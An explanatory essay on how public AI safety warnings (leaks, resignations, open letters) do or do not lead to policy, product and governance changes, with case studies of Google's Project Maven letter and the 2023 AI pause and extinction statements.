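# What Happens After an AI Safety Warning Becomes Public

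## How a public warning can lead to change, and how to tell whether it did

In a public warning, someone states publicly that a product, practice or technology is dangerous. Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come from insiders, people who work or used to work at the companies that build it. These companies test their systems in private, so insiders often know things that regulators, customers and outside scientists cannot look up. Much of the concern is about the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at such laboratories between 2023 and September 2026.

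Some public warnings were soon followed by new laws, product changes or a reshuffled board, while others were followed by no change. It is hard to tell which warnings caused the changes that followed them, partly because the person who gave the warning, the company and the politician who acts all have reasons to describe events in a way that suits them.

### Leaks, resignations and open letters

A leak is the publication of internal documents without the organisation's consent. Typically an employee gives a memo or a set of test results to a reporter, who confirms that it is genuine, asks the company for comment and publishes. Readers then see the company's own words, so executives can complain about missing context but can't easily call the author ignorant. A regulator can cite the document when demanding more papers, a legislator can read it out at a hearing, and a lawyer for injured customers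 or angry investors can learn from it what to ask for in court. Leaks usually come without a request for a particular change, because the memo's author wrote it for some other purpose and the leaker may stay anonymous and never propose a remedy.

A resignation warning occurs when someone quits and publicly gives a safety concern as the reason. The public has only that person's word unless colleagues or documents support it. Managers are affected first, since they have lost a skilled worker and may lose more. Everyone else hears through the press or social media, though a legislator can also call the person as a witness.

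An open letter is a signed public text that asks a named party to act. Because the letter states both the request and the addressee, anyone can later check whether the addressee complied. The signers' leverage depends on who they are. Employees who write to their own chief executive have leverage because the company needs their work, while professors who write to a government have little beyond their reputations. A letter that a thousand people will sign is often vaguer than one that only ten would.

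All of these overlap with whistleblowing. A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger, either publicly or to someone who can act on it. Many whistleblowers report confidentially to a regulator and never warn the public.

The effect of a warning depends at least as much on who receives it as on its form. A manager can withdraw a product the same day, but works for the firm that profits from it. Regulators can issue orders and fines only within the powers that existing law gives them. Legislators can create new powers, but this is slow and requires a majority. Courts can demand documents and award damages, but only after somebody sues. Investors can sell or vote their shares, and customers can cancel contracts, without needing evidence that would satisfy a judge.

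### What counts as a change

A policy change is a new law, rule, enforcement action or official programme. A product change alters, restricts, pauses or withdraws a product or its development. A governance change alters who makes decisions within an organisation, or the contracts and rules that bind it. Examples include creating a safety committee with a veto and removing a gag clause from employment contracts.

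Front-page stories, view counts, hearings, worried statements from senators and bills that never reach a vote show that people noticed a warning. They may be steps towards a change, but a warning can get all of them without changing anything. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a Washington think tank's guide for policymakers, makes the same distinction within government. An idea can reach the agenda, where it competes with others, and still fail. Adoption happens only when officials select the idea and formally make it public policy.

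Voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company that no law directly enforces, are hard to judge. A commitment means more than news coverage because reporters and staff can hold the company to it, but less than a rule because the company can quietly drop it. It makes sense to check what the company did after promising.

### Why some warnings carry further than others

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman built a theory on the choice between leaving an unsatisfactory organisation and complaining to it. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as "the attempt to improve it through communication". *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty holds a person back, and voice as demanding, since complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. That roughly fits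 a shopper changing brands, but an engineer who resigns gives up a salary, colleagues and any further influence on the product. Hirschman later discussed situations in which voice deserves more weight, including ones where the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit. He also thought people could combine exit and voice, as someone does by resigning in order to be heard. The sacrifice makes the warning more believable, because few people give up a good job over a point they doubt. It also ends their access to the organisation, so the warning starts to become outdated as soon as it appears. A leaker who stays keeps that access but risks dismissal. Signers of an open letter spread the risk, since a company can fire one critic far more easily than several hundred.

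A warning can also be correct and widely heard but badly timed. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), as summarised by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams of activity, concerned with problems, policies and politics. A policy window is a short period when the three meet, so that a problem has people's attention, a workable proposal exists, and politicians have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the proposal may have to come before the attention, because policymakers often turn to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a Commons Library resource for campaigners, recommends having the proposal ready and the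 problem well documented in advance. A leak or a resignation can bring a problem to attention overnight, but it seldom comes with a draft bill and never with a majority to pass one, so a lot depends on whether somebody has already written the bill.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers an explanation for why one warning spreads while an almost identical one does not. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, someone voices a fear, and others who know little about the matter treat the fear as information and adopt it. Still others go along because they want approval or fear criticism, whatever they privately think. Each repetition makes examples easier to recall, which makes the belief seem more plausible, so more people repeat it.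 People with good information of their own may resist, but most have none. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and found them in government, business, the media and activist groups.

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that campaigns that set off cascades often do good by rousing an apathetic public and forcing debate on long-neglected problems. "Cascade" should therefore not be read as a synonym for panic. Cascades can spread both true and false beliefs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post that passed 100 million views within days, and Lichtenberg rightly concluded that such reach is no evidence for the claim itself.

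Kuran and Sunstein's main example shows how a belief can spread before there is good evidence for it. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State, with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. A neighbourhood and a school later went up on and around the site. In 1978 the local paper ran frightening stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs began taking a petition door to door, and within about two months the state health commissioner had declared an emergency. Anyone who questioned the health data risked being treated as part of a cover-up. Yet Kuran and Sunstein conclude from the follow-up studies that nobody ever proved the site posed a significant risk to anyone.

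They use their account to support a thesis, and they rely heavily on Gibbs's own books and a sceptical one by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) raised a deeper objection to treating public alarm as an error for experts to correct. In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's later work, they argued that rules about risk also endorse some contested cultural visions over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis leaves this out. Residents who want a chemical dump removed may be overestimating the odds of cancer, but they may also have a view about what companies are entitled to leave under a school. So a law that follows a poorly supported warning isn't necessarily a bad one, and whether a warning was true has to be judged separately from whether it worked.

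### "It happened afterwards"

In 1980, two years after the Love Canal stories, the US Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein call the publicity crucial to the law's passage, but they also say that officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been working on a draft even before the burst of publicity in 1978. The stories helped pass a law that was already being drafted.

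A change that follows a warning may have other causes. It may already have been under way, or an accident or scandal may have prompted both the warning and the change. Companies revise their products every few weeks and legislators file bills all year, so anyone who looks long enough can find an apparent consequence of any warning. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning, so the next best thing is to grade the evidence for each link in the chain from warning to change.

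An effect is *direct* if the actor who made the change names the warning as the reason, or acted within days of it and no other cause is apparent. It is *contributory* if the warning was one of several documented causes, as with Superfund. It is *unproven* if the only evidence is that the change came after the warning.

The "no rival cause" condition can rule out a case that otherwise looks direct. In May 1980 the *New York Times* gave front-page coverage to a leaked study that reported chromosome damage in eleven of thirty-six Love Canal residents. EPA reviewers had not yet checked the study, and other scientists later discredited it. That same month President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. But residents had just held two EPA officials hostage, and Carter, who was fighting for his party's nomination, needed the support of New York's governor. The leak can therefore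 be called a contributory cause at most.

An invented case illustrates all the grades. Suppose a company called Fernhill sells an AI tutor to schools, and in March a newspaper publishes a leaked test report in which the tutor gives children dangerous advice about dieting. Two days later Fernhill blocks the topic and cites the newspaper story in its notice to schools, so this product change is graded direct. In June the state education agency bans the tutor from primary schools, citing the leaked report, a complaint that parents filed in January, and its own tests. This policy change is contributory because the leak was only one of the agency's stated grounds. In November Fernhill appoints two independent directors, which a large shareholder had been demanding for a year. Nobody at the company has connected the appointments with the leak, so this governance change is unproven. The grade would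 rise to contributory if board minutes later showed that the board had discussed the leak alongside the shareholder's demand.

Each grade applies to one warning and one change, so the same leak can receive several grades. A grade measures how good the evidence is, not how much the change mattered. "Unproven" doesn't mean "no effect", since companies seldom publish their reasons and some would rather not admit that a critic influenced them.

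Even a "direct" link is less certain than it sounds. A senator may cite a famous whistleblower to win support for a bill that was already planned. Timing can also hide a real effect. A reporter who asks a company for comment alerts it before publication, so a change that the leak caused can come a day before the leak is published. Still, a decision-maker citing the warning, or a two-day gap between the warning and the change, is much better evidence than a two-year gap with an election in the middle.

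### The warnings nobody remembers

Grading helps assess individual cases, but it doesn't correct for how they were chosen. Famous warnings are mostly famous because something followed, so studying them introduces selection bias, because the sample depends on the outcome being studied.

Studying only the warnings people remember can make warnings seem far more effective than they are. In a made-up example, insiders issue 100 warnings, and 10 of them lead to a change. Ten years later, people remember 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the other 90. Anyone who studies the 12 remembered warnings will find that two-thirds of them led to a change, when the true rate was one in ten.

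Even the failed warnings that people remember are unrepresentative. Early tips about the financier Bernard Madoff drew little response from the US securities regulator, and they are well known only because his fraud later collapsed. If the tips had been wrong, they would have been forgotten. When an engineer writes a memo and a manager fixes the fault, there is no public warning to study, so public warnings come disproportionately from places where speaking up internally had already failed. The literature on the subject has the same weakness. Kuran and Sunstein wrote "We plead guilty!" about their own choice of vivid examples to persuade readers that vivid examples mislead people.

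A handful of well-known cases can therefore show how a warning led to a change, step by step. It can't show how often that happens. For the how, it helps to put the same questions to every case, including the ones where nothing followed:

1. What evidence did the public see? A document, a dataset and a worried paragraph are very different things, and corroboration, meaning independent confirmation by documents, data or other insiders, counts for a lot.
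2. What exactly did the person ask for? "Remove this feature" has a yes-or-no answer. "Take safety seriously" lets any company agree and do nothing.
3. Could the addressee do it? A chief executive can cancel a contract, but can't bind competitors.
4. What would complying cost? If a company deletes a paragraph from a rulebook after a leak, that says little about whether it would delay its main product for the same reason.
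5. How long did the change take? A short delay makes the cause easier to establish. A long one may only mean that legislatures are slow: Superfund passed two years after the Love Canal emergency of 1978, even with a draft already under way.
6. Did it last? Superfund did: by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites. A company's promise may not survive its next product launch, and a warning that won a six-month pause should not get the same credit as one that changed the law for a generation.

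## The Google staff letter against Project Maven, 2018

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to take the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Two months later Google announced it would leave when its contract ended, and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Other contractors had been doing the Maven work for years by then.

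### The contract and the letter

The Pentagon started Maven because its drones were collecting far more video than its analysts could watch. The deputy defence secretary wrote in the founding memo that the department had to "move much faster" on AI (Department of Defense, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, 2017). The first task was machine vision, which involves training software on labelled images to recognise the same kinds of object in new footage. The Department of Defense listed 38 classes of object for the software to find, especially in the fight against the Islamic State. People familiar with the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select targets or order strikes (*The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*).

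Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 without announcing it. Its agreement with an intermediary, ECS Federal, barred press releases without mutual consent, according to emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Many employees found out only in late February 2018, when details appeared on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* made the work public about a week later. Google responded that it was supplying open-source software that flagged images for human review, "for non-offensive uses only". This confirmed Google's involvement, so the argument was about whether it should have signed the contract.

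The signers asked Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a strict policy against building warfare technology, as CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project* reported. They also warned that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand". More than 3,000 people had signed when the *New York Times* published the letter. By June, more than 4,000 had signed. About a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

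Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 31 May The Intercept published leaked emails that put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and showed that its sales team expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, had warned colleagues that a link to weapons would be "red meat to the media".

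### What Google conceded

The next day Greene told cloud staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The signers had asked Google to cancel the existing contract, but it would run until March 2019. Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company "honors its contracts".

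The evidence for what caused Google's decision is unusually good. Three people told Gizmodo what Greene had said at the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven* quotes the report as saying that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The link is therefore direct, but that rating applies to the staff protest as a whole. The backlash also included resignations, press coverage and an outside petition from the Tech Workers Coalition, and nobody can separate the letter's effect from theirs. The leaked emails may have affected the timing, since The Intercept had asked Google for comment before publishing them.

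Google made its second concession on 7 June, when it published its AI Principles. Alongside seven general aims, such as being "socially beneficial", the company listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

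This pledge was narrower than the signers' second request. Maven itself might not have broken it, since the main purpose of software that labels trucks in drone video isn't obviously to injure people. The pledge was also voluntary, and CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai didn't specify how anyone would hold Google to it.

The protest helped bring about the principles. The letter had asked for a policy, and by mid-April *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018) cited reports that Google was working on one. But Greene wrote that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, before any protest, and CBS News described years of patchwork policies on the same questions. Greene had an obvious motive to present a concession as a plan. Even so, her account is compatible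 with the protest having had an effect, since Google may have vaguely intended to write rules for years and then written them in three months because its engineers were furious.

The pledge had some effect beyond Maven. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, a spokesperson said Google couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and lacked some of the security clearances. The missing clearances might have been enough on their own, so the pledge was at most a contributing factor.

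### Why the staff had leverage

Pichai could grant both requests by himself, without a new law or agreement from competitors. Anyone could check whether he had complied.

Complying also cost Google little, at least at first. Even the larger figure of $15 million was small for a company of its size. The executives hoped for more, and their emails tied Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, but it is easier for a company to give up revenue it hopes for than revenue it already earns.

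The signers' skills also mattered. They reportedly included dozens of senior engineers, at a time when companies were competing hard for people who could build machine-learning systems. The letter didn't say whether the signers would refuse military work, but the dozen employees who left made that threat believable. One of them told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join Google, a worrying remark for an employer that depends on recruiting researchers. Google had also long encouraged staff to argue about products, and its mailing lists gave them a place to organise.

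### The pledge disappears

Google had been moving back towards military work well before it changed its rules. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, the successor to JEDI. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, which they believed broke the AI Principles. *TIME*'s account, quoted in Slashdot's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts*, describes a dispute between the AI laboratory and the cloud business that sold the laboratory's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's.

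On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue. It replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They cited global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025), and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. The post did not mention the dropped promises, according to Fortune (2025).

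Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* reported that the change alarmed employees. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Google to criticise the new wording as vague. Google did not restore the pledge, which had lasted six years and eight months.

### Where the Maven work went

When one firm refuses a job and another takes it, the result is substitution. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had picked up Maven by December 2019, according to AI News (2019), so any gap after Google's contract ended was nine months at most. Palantir has been the project's main industry partner ever since, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

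The programme grew after the letter. A five-year contract worth up to $480 million was to expand Palantir's Maven system from hundreds of users to thousands, according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told Pentagon leaders that the system would become an official programme of record, which secures its long-term use across the US military, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*.

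Palantir's later system was more than a continuation of Google's work on Maven. Google's part was to recognise objects in drone video, while the later system also combines satellite images, social media and many other sources. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts that Palantir took over Google's work, because public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing for Maven. Amazon already had some of the work while Google was there. No one can say how Maven would have developed if Google had stayed.

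The letter arguably succeeded at Google, but for Project Maven it may have changed only the supplier. The staff said that Google should not be in the business of war, and for almost seven years the company had a public rule against building weapons. Google cited that rule when it gave up a chance at a far larger contract. But a month after the news broke, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million, and there is no sign that Google's exit slowed the project.

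The right reading depends on what a signer wanted. Signers who didn't want to work on drone targeting, or for a company that did, got what they asked for, but those who thought people rather than algorithms should do this work got nothing. A letter to Pichai could not have kept algorithms out of it, because he had no authority over the Pentagon or its other suppliers. The Tech Workers Coalition saw this problem, and its April 2018 petition asked IBM, Amazon and other big technology companies to refuse Pentagon work too. Amazon has since agreed to let the military use its AI on classified systems for any lawful purpose.

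### The letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept the same "any lawful purpose" terms. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and told the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google, tried to stop the company from signing. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a petition from about 250 colleagues to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight that senior policy staff never evaluated. In March Dean signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic, which Turner believes helped to stall Google's negotiations. This is the organiser's own view, but a *New York Times* report that Turner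 quotes gives it some support: officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018, and the brief added to their worries. The Pentagon still had less trust in Google because of the Maven protest a year after the pledge ended.

Quartz (2026) reported that in late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon, because staff would have no way of knowing how the military used their technology. The signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google still signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight,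 but experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

The request was as clear as the one in 2018, and Pichai could again have granted it alone, but doing so had become riskier. Anthropic's treatment showed the harm that refusing the deal might bring, and OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms, so Google could argue that a refusal would leave it isolated. Its employees also had less leverage. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' influence, and that Google had learned from 2018 and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many staff didn't know about the deal because management never announced it. About 1,000 people eventually signed the letter, a quarter of the Maven total.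 All of them worked at Google, whereas the July 2026 letter on the pace of AI had signers from several laboratories.

OpenAI made some concessions over its own Pentagon deal. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior person resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Staff dissent was at most a contributing cause of the concessions.

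People kept leaving Google. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June over the military contracts. Dean left in August, though Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, quit in October over ongoing contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

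Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract in this period, apparently after an internal ethics review. It is unproven whether staff pressure had anything to do with the decision.

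## The 2023 letters on pausing AI and on extinction

The Maven letter went to a chief executive who could grant its request. Three warnings in the spring of 2023 reached far more people, but no single person could act on them. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for six months. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, said he had left Google so he could speak about the dangers. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction.

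No laboratory paused, but several governments took measures on AI by the end of 2023. Britain's prime minister quoted the extinction statement when he explained his government's measures.

### What each warning asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. The letter asked every laboratory to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, governments should impose it. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit them.

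FLI also asked governments for a longer list of measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the organisation wasn't asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on sale.

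More than 1,100 people initially signed the pause letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Fortune, 2023). FLI later counted 31,810 signatures. The request was precise enough for anyone to check whether it had been met, but no single party could grant it, because each laboratory could stop only its own training runs and would then have to trust its competitors to do the same.

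Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks that systems like GPT-4 depend on. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He wrote that he had left Google so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. It was unusual for someone resigning with a warning to accuse his employer of nothing. He also didn't ask anyone for a specific measure.

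The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It is not addressed to anyone and does not commit its signers to anything. CAIS said it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the worry.

This helps to explain who signed. The signatories included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, James Manyika of Google, Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a US congressman. In 2025, Hassabis and Manyika explained why Google had dropped its list of forbidden AI applications.

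### Why people signed a letter they did not expect to work

For *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter what they had hoped for. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer really expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

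The signatories mostly wanted the letter to draw attention to AI's risks. Some hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Others hoped to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public admission by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies.

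The sample is small, and only about a quarter of those contacted replied. Most of the conversations took place in April and May, when it was already fairly clear that no pause was coming, so it was easy for signatories to say they had never expected one. But some also admitted signing the letter without finishing it, which they would probably not have done if they were trying to look wise.

If the pause letter was meant to attract attention, it succeeded within days. But its request had a serious weakness, because a company can easily refuse something that the people asking for it consider unrealistic.

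### No laboratory paused

The six-month pause would have run until late September 2023. On 10 May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and it released Gemini in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. The same month, Musk, the best-known signer, announced his own AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that none of the executives who had called for a moratorium kept to it.

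OpenAI came closest to pausing. Altman told a Senate hearing on 16 May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Taken literally, that is close to what FLI had asked for. But OpenAI presented this as its own timetable, and Altman had already complained in April that the letter lacked technical nuance. The company made no verifiable promise to stop, and it kept improving and selling GPT-4.

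OpenAI had written that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might be important "at some point". FLI cited this statement against the company in its letter and added, "That point is now", but OpenAI evidently disagreed.

Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, and that he thought they had slowed down. But he also said it was impossible to know whether they would otherwise have rushed even faster.

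### What governments did instead

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, guard the models against theft and develop ways to mark AI-made content. Some of these commitments resemble FLI's list, but a link to the letters is unproven. The administration had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT made AI a pressing subject for governments, and it had its own reasons to seek commitments from the companies.

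President Biden went further on 30 October with Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. FLI had asked for almost exactly this kind of tracking.

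The stated reasons for the order were different, however. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and threats to national security, and it mentions neither letter. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and had been alarmed by voice cloning. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. The letters may well have helped bring AI to the president's attention, but their effect on the order is unproven.

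The evidence is much better in Britain. When the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said publicly that the government was looking very carefully at the matter. Eight days after the statement was published, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 26 October, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. In the same speech, he quoted the statement in full as the view of hundreds of leading experts, though he told people not to lose sleep over the risk.

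The statement therefore contributed to both the summit and the institute, but it wasn't a direct cause of either, because Sunak had other reasons. Six days before the statement came out, he had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis and discussed existential threats with them. He openly wanted Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation. In April his government had put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models, and that taskforce later became the institute.

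The evidence linking the pause letter to the summit is weaker. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act cited the letter in their own open letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared its basic concern, and they asked world leaders to convene a summit on AI. Whether their request influenced Sunak is unproven.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the same time, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. That institute grew out of Biden's order and a wish to match the British one, so it is also unproven that the letters contributed to its creation.

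Hinton's departure fell between the two letters, and he signed the second. Nobody can separate its effect from theirs.

### What became of the measures

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Because it was an executive order, he could revoke it with his signature alone.

The institutes lasted better, though both governments dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its emphasis to crime, cyberattacks and weapons, but the institute kept testing models. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments had hired people and given them work, and a new minister finds it easier to rename such an office than to close it.

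The Bletchley summit was the first in a series. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi had "action" and "impact" in their titles instead of "safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. No law enforced the voluntary commitments of 2023, so nobody had to repeal them. The White House used voluntary commitments again in September 2026 with its Accord on Super Intelligence.

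### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, attacked the pause letter as soon as it became public, in an essay titled *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They thought FLI had replaced actual problems with speculative versions of them. For example, FLI worried about a flood of machine-made propaganda, when people were already being harmed by relying on chatbots that get facts wrong. They also thought that exaggerating what AI could do helped the companies building it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of language models, was the letter's first citation. Its authors publicly rejected the letter on similar grounds.

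Kayser-Bril, writing for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, accuses AI companies of talking about future catastrophe so that discrimination and deepfakes look small, and so that only the people who build the systems seem fit to control them. The article compares this to tobacco companies answering evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who repeated the wording of the extinction statement in September 2023 and praised the voluntary American rules moments later. Within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

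The signatories replied that governments can deal with both kinds of risk. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate problems, and argued that industry and governments "need to also seriously confront" the larger one. The MIT interviews partly support him, since many people who signed FLI's letter were mainly worried about the problems that its critics accused it of ignoring. Survey experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025 also partly support him, since people who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and legislators' time may be more limited than the public's concern.

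Kayser-Bril's case about Europe is also unproven, because it rests only on the order of events. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules for uses such as hiring software and added binding duties for the developers of the most capable models. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the older rules, it talked about competitiveness and the burden on business, and extinction had little to do with the proposal.

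The companies' response to proposed binding rules is a better test of their motives. In May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. *Time* then reported that OpenAI had been lobbying EU officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the Act's high-risk category while Altman toured the world calling for regulation.

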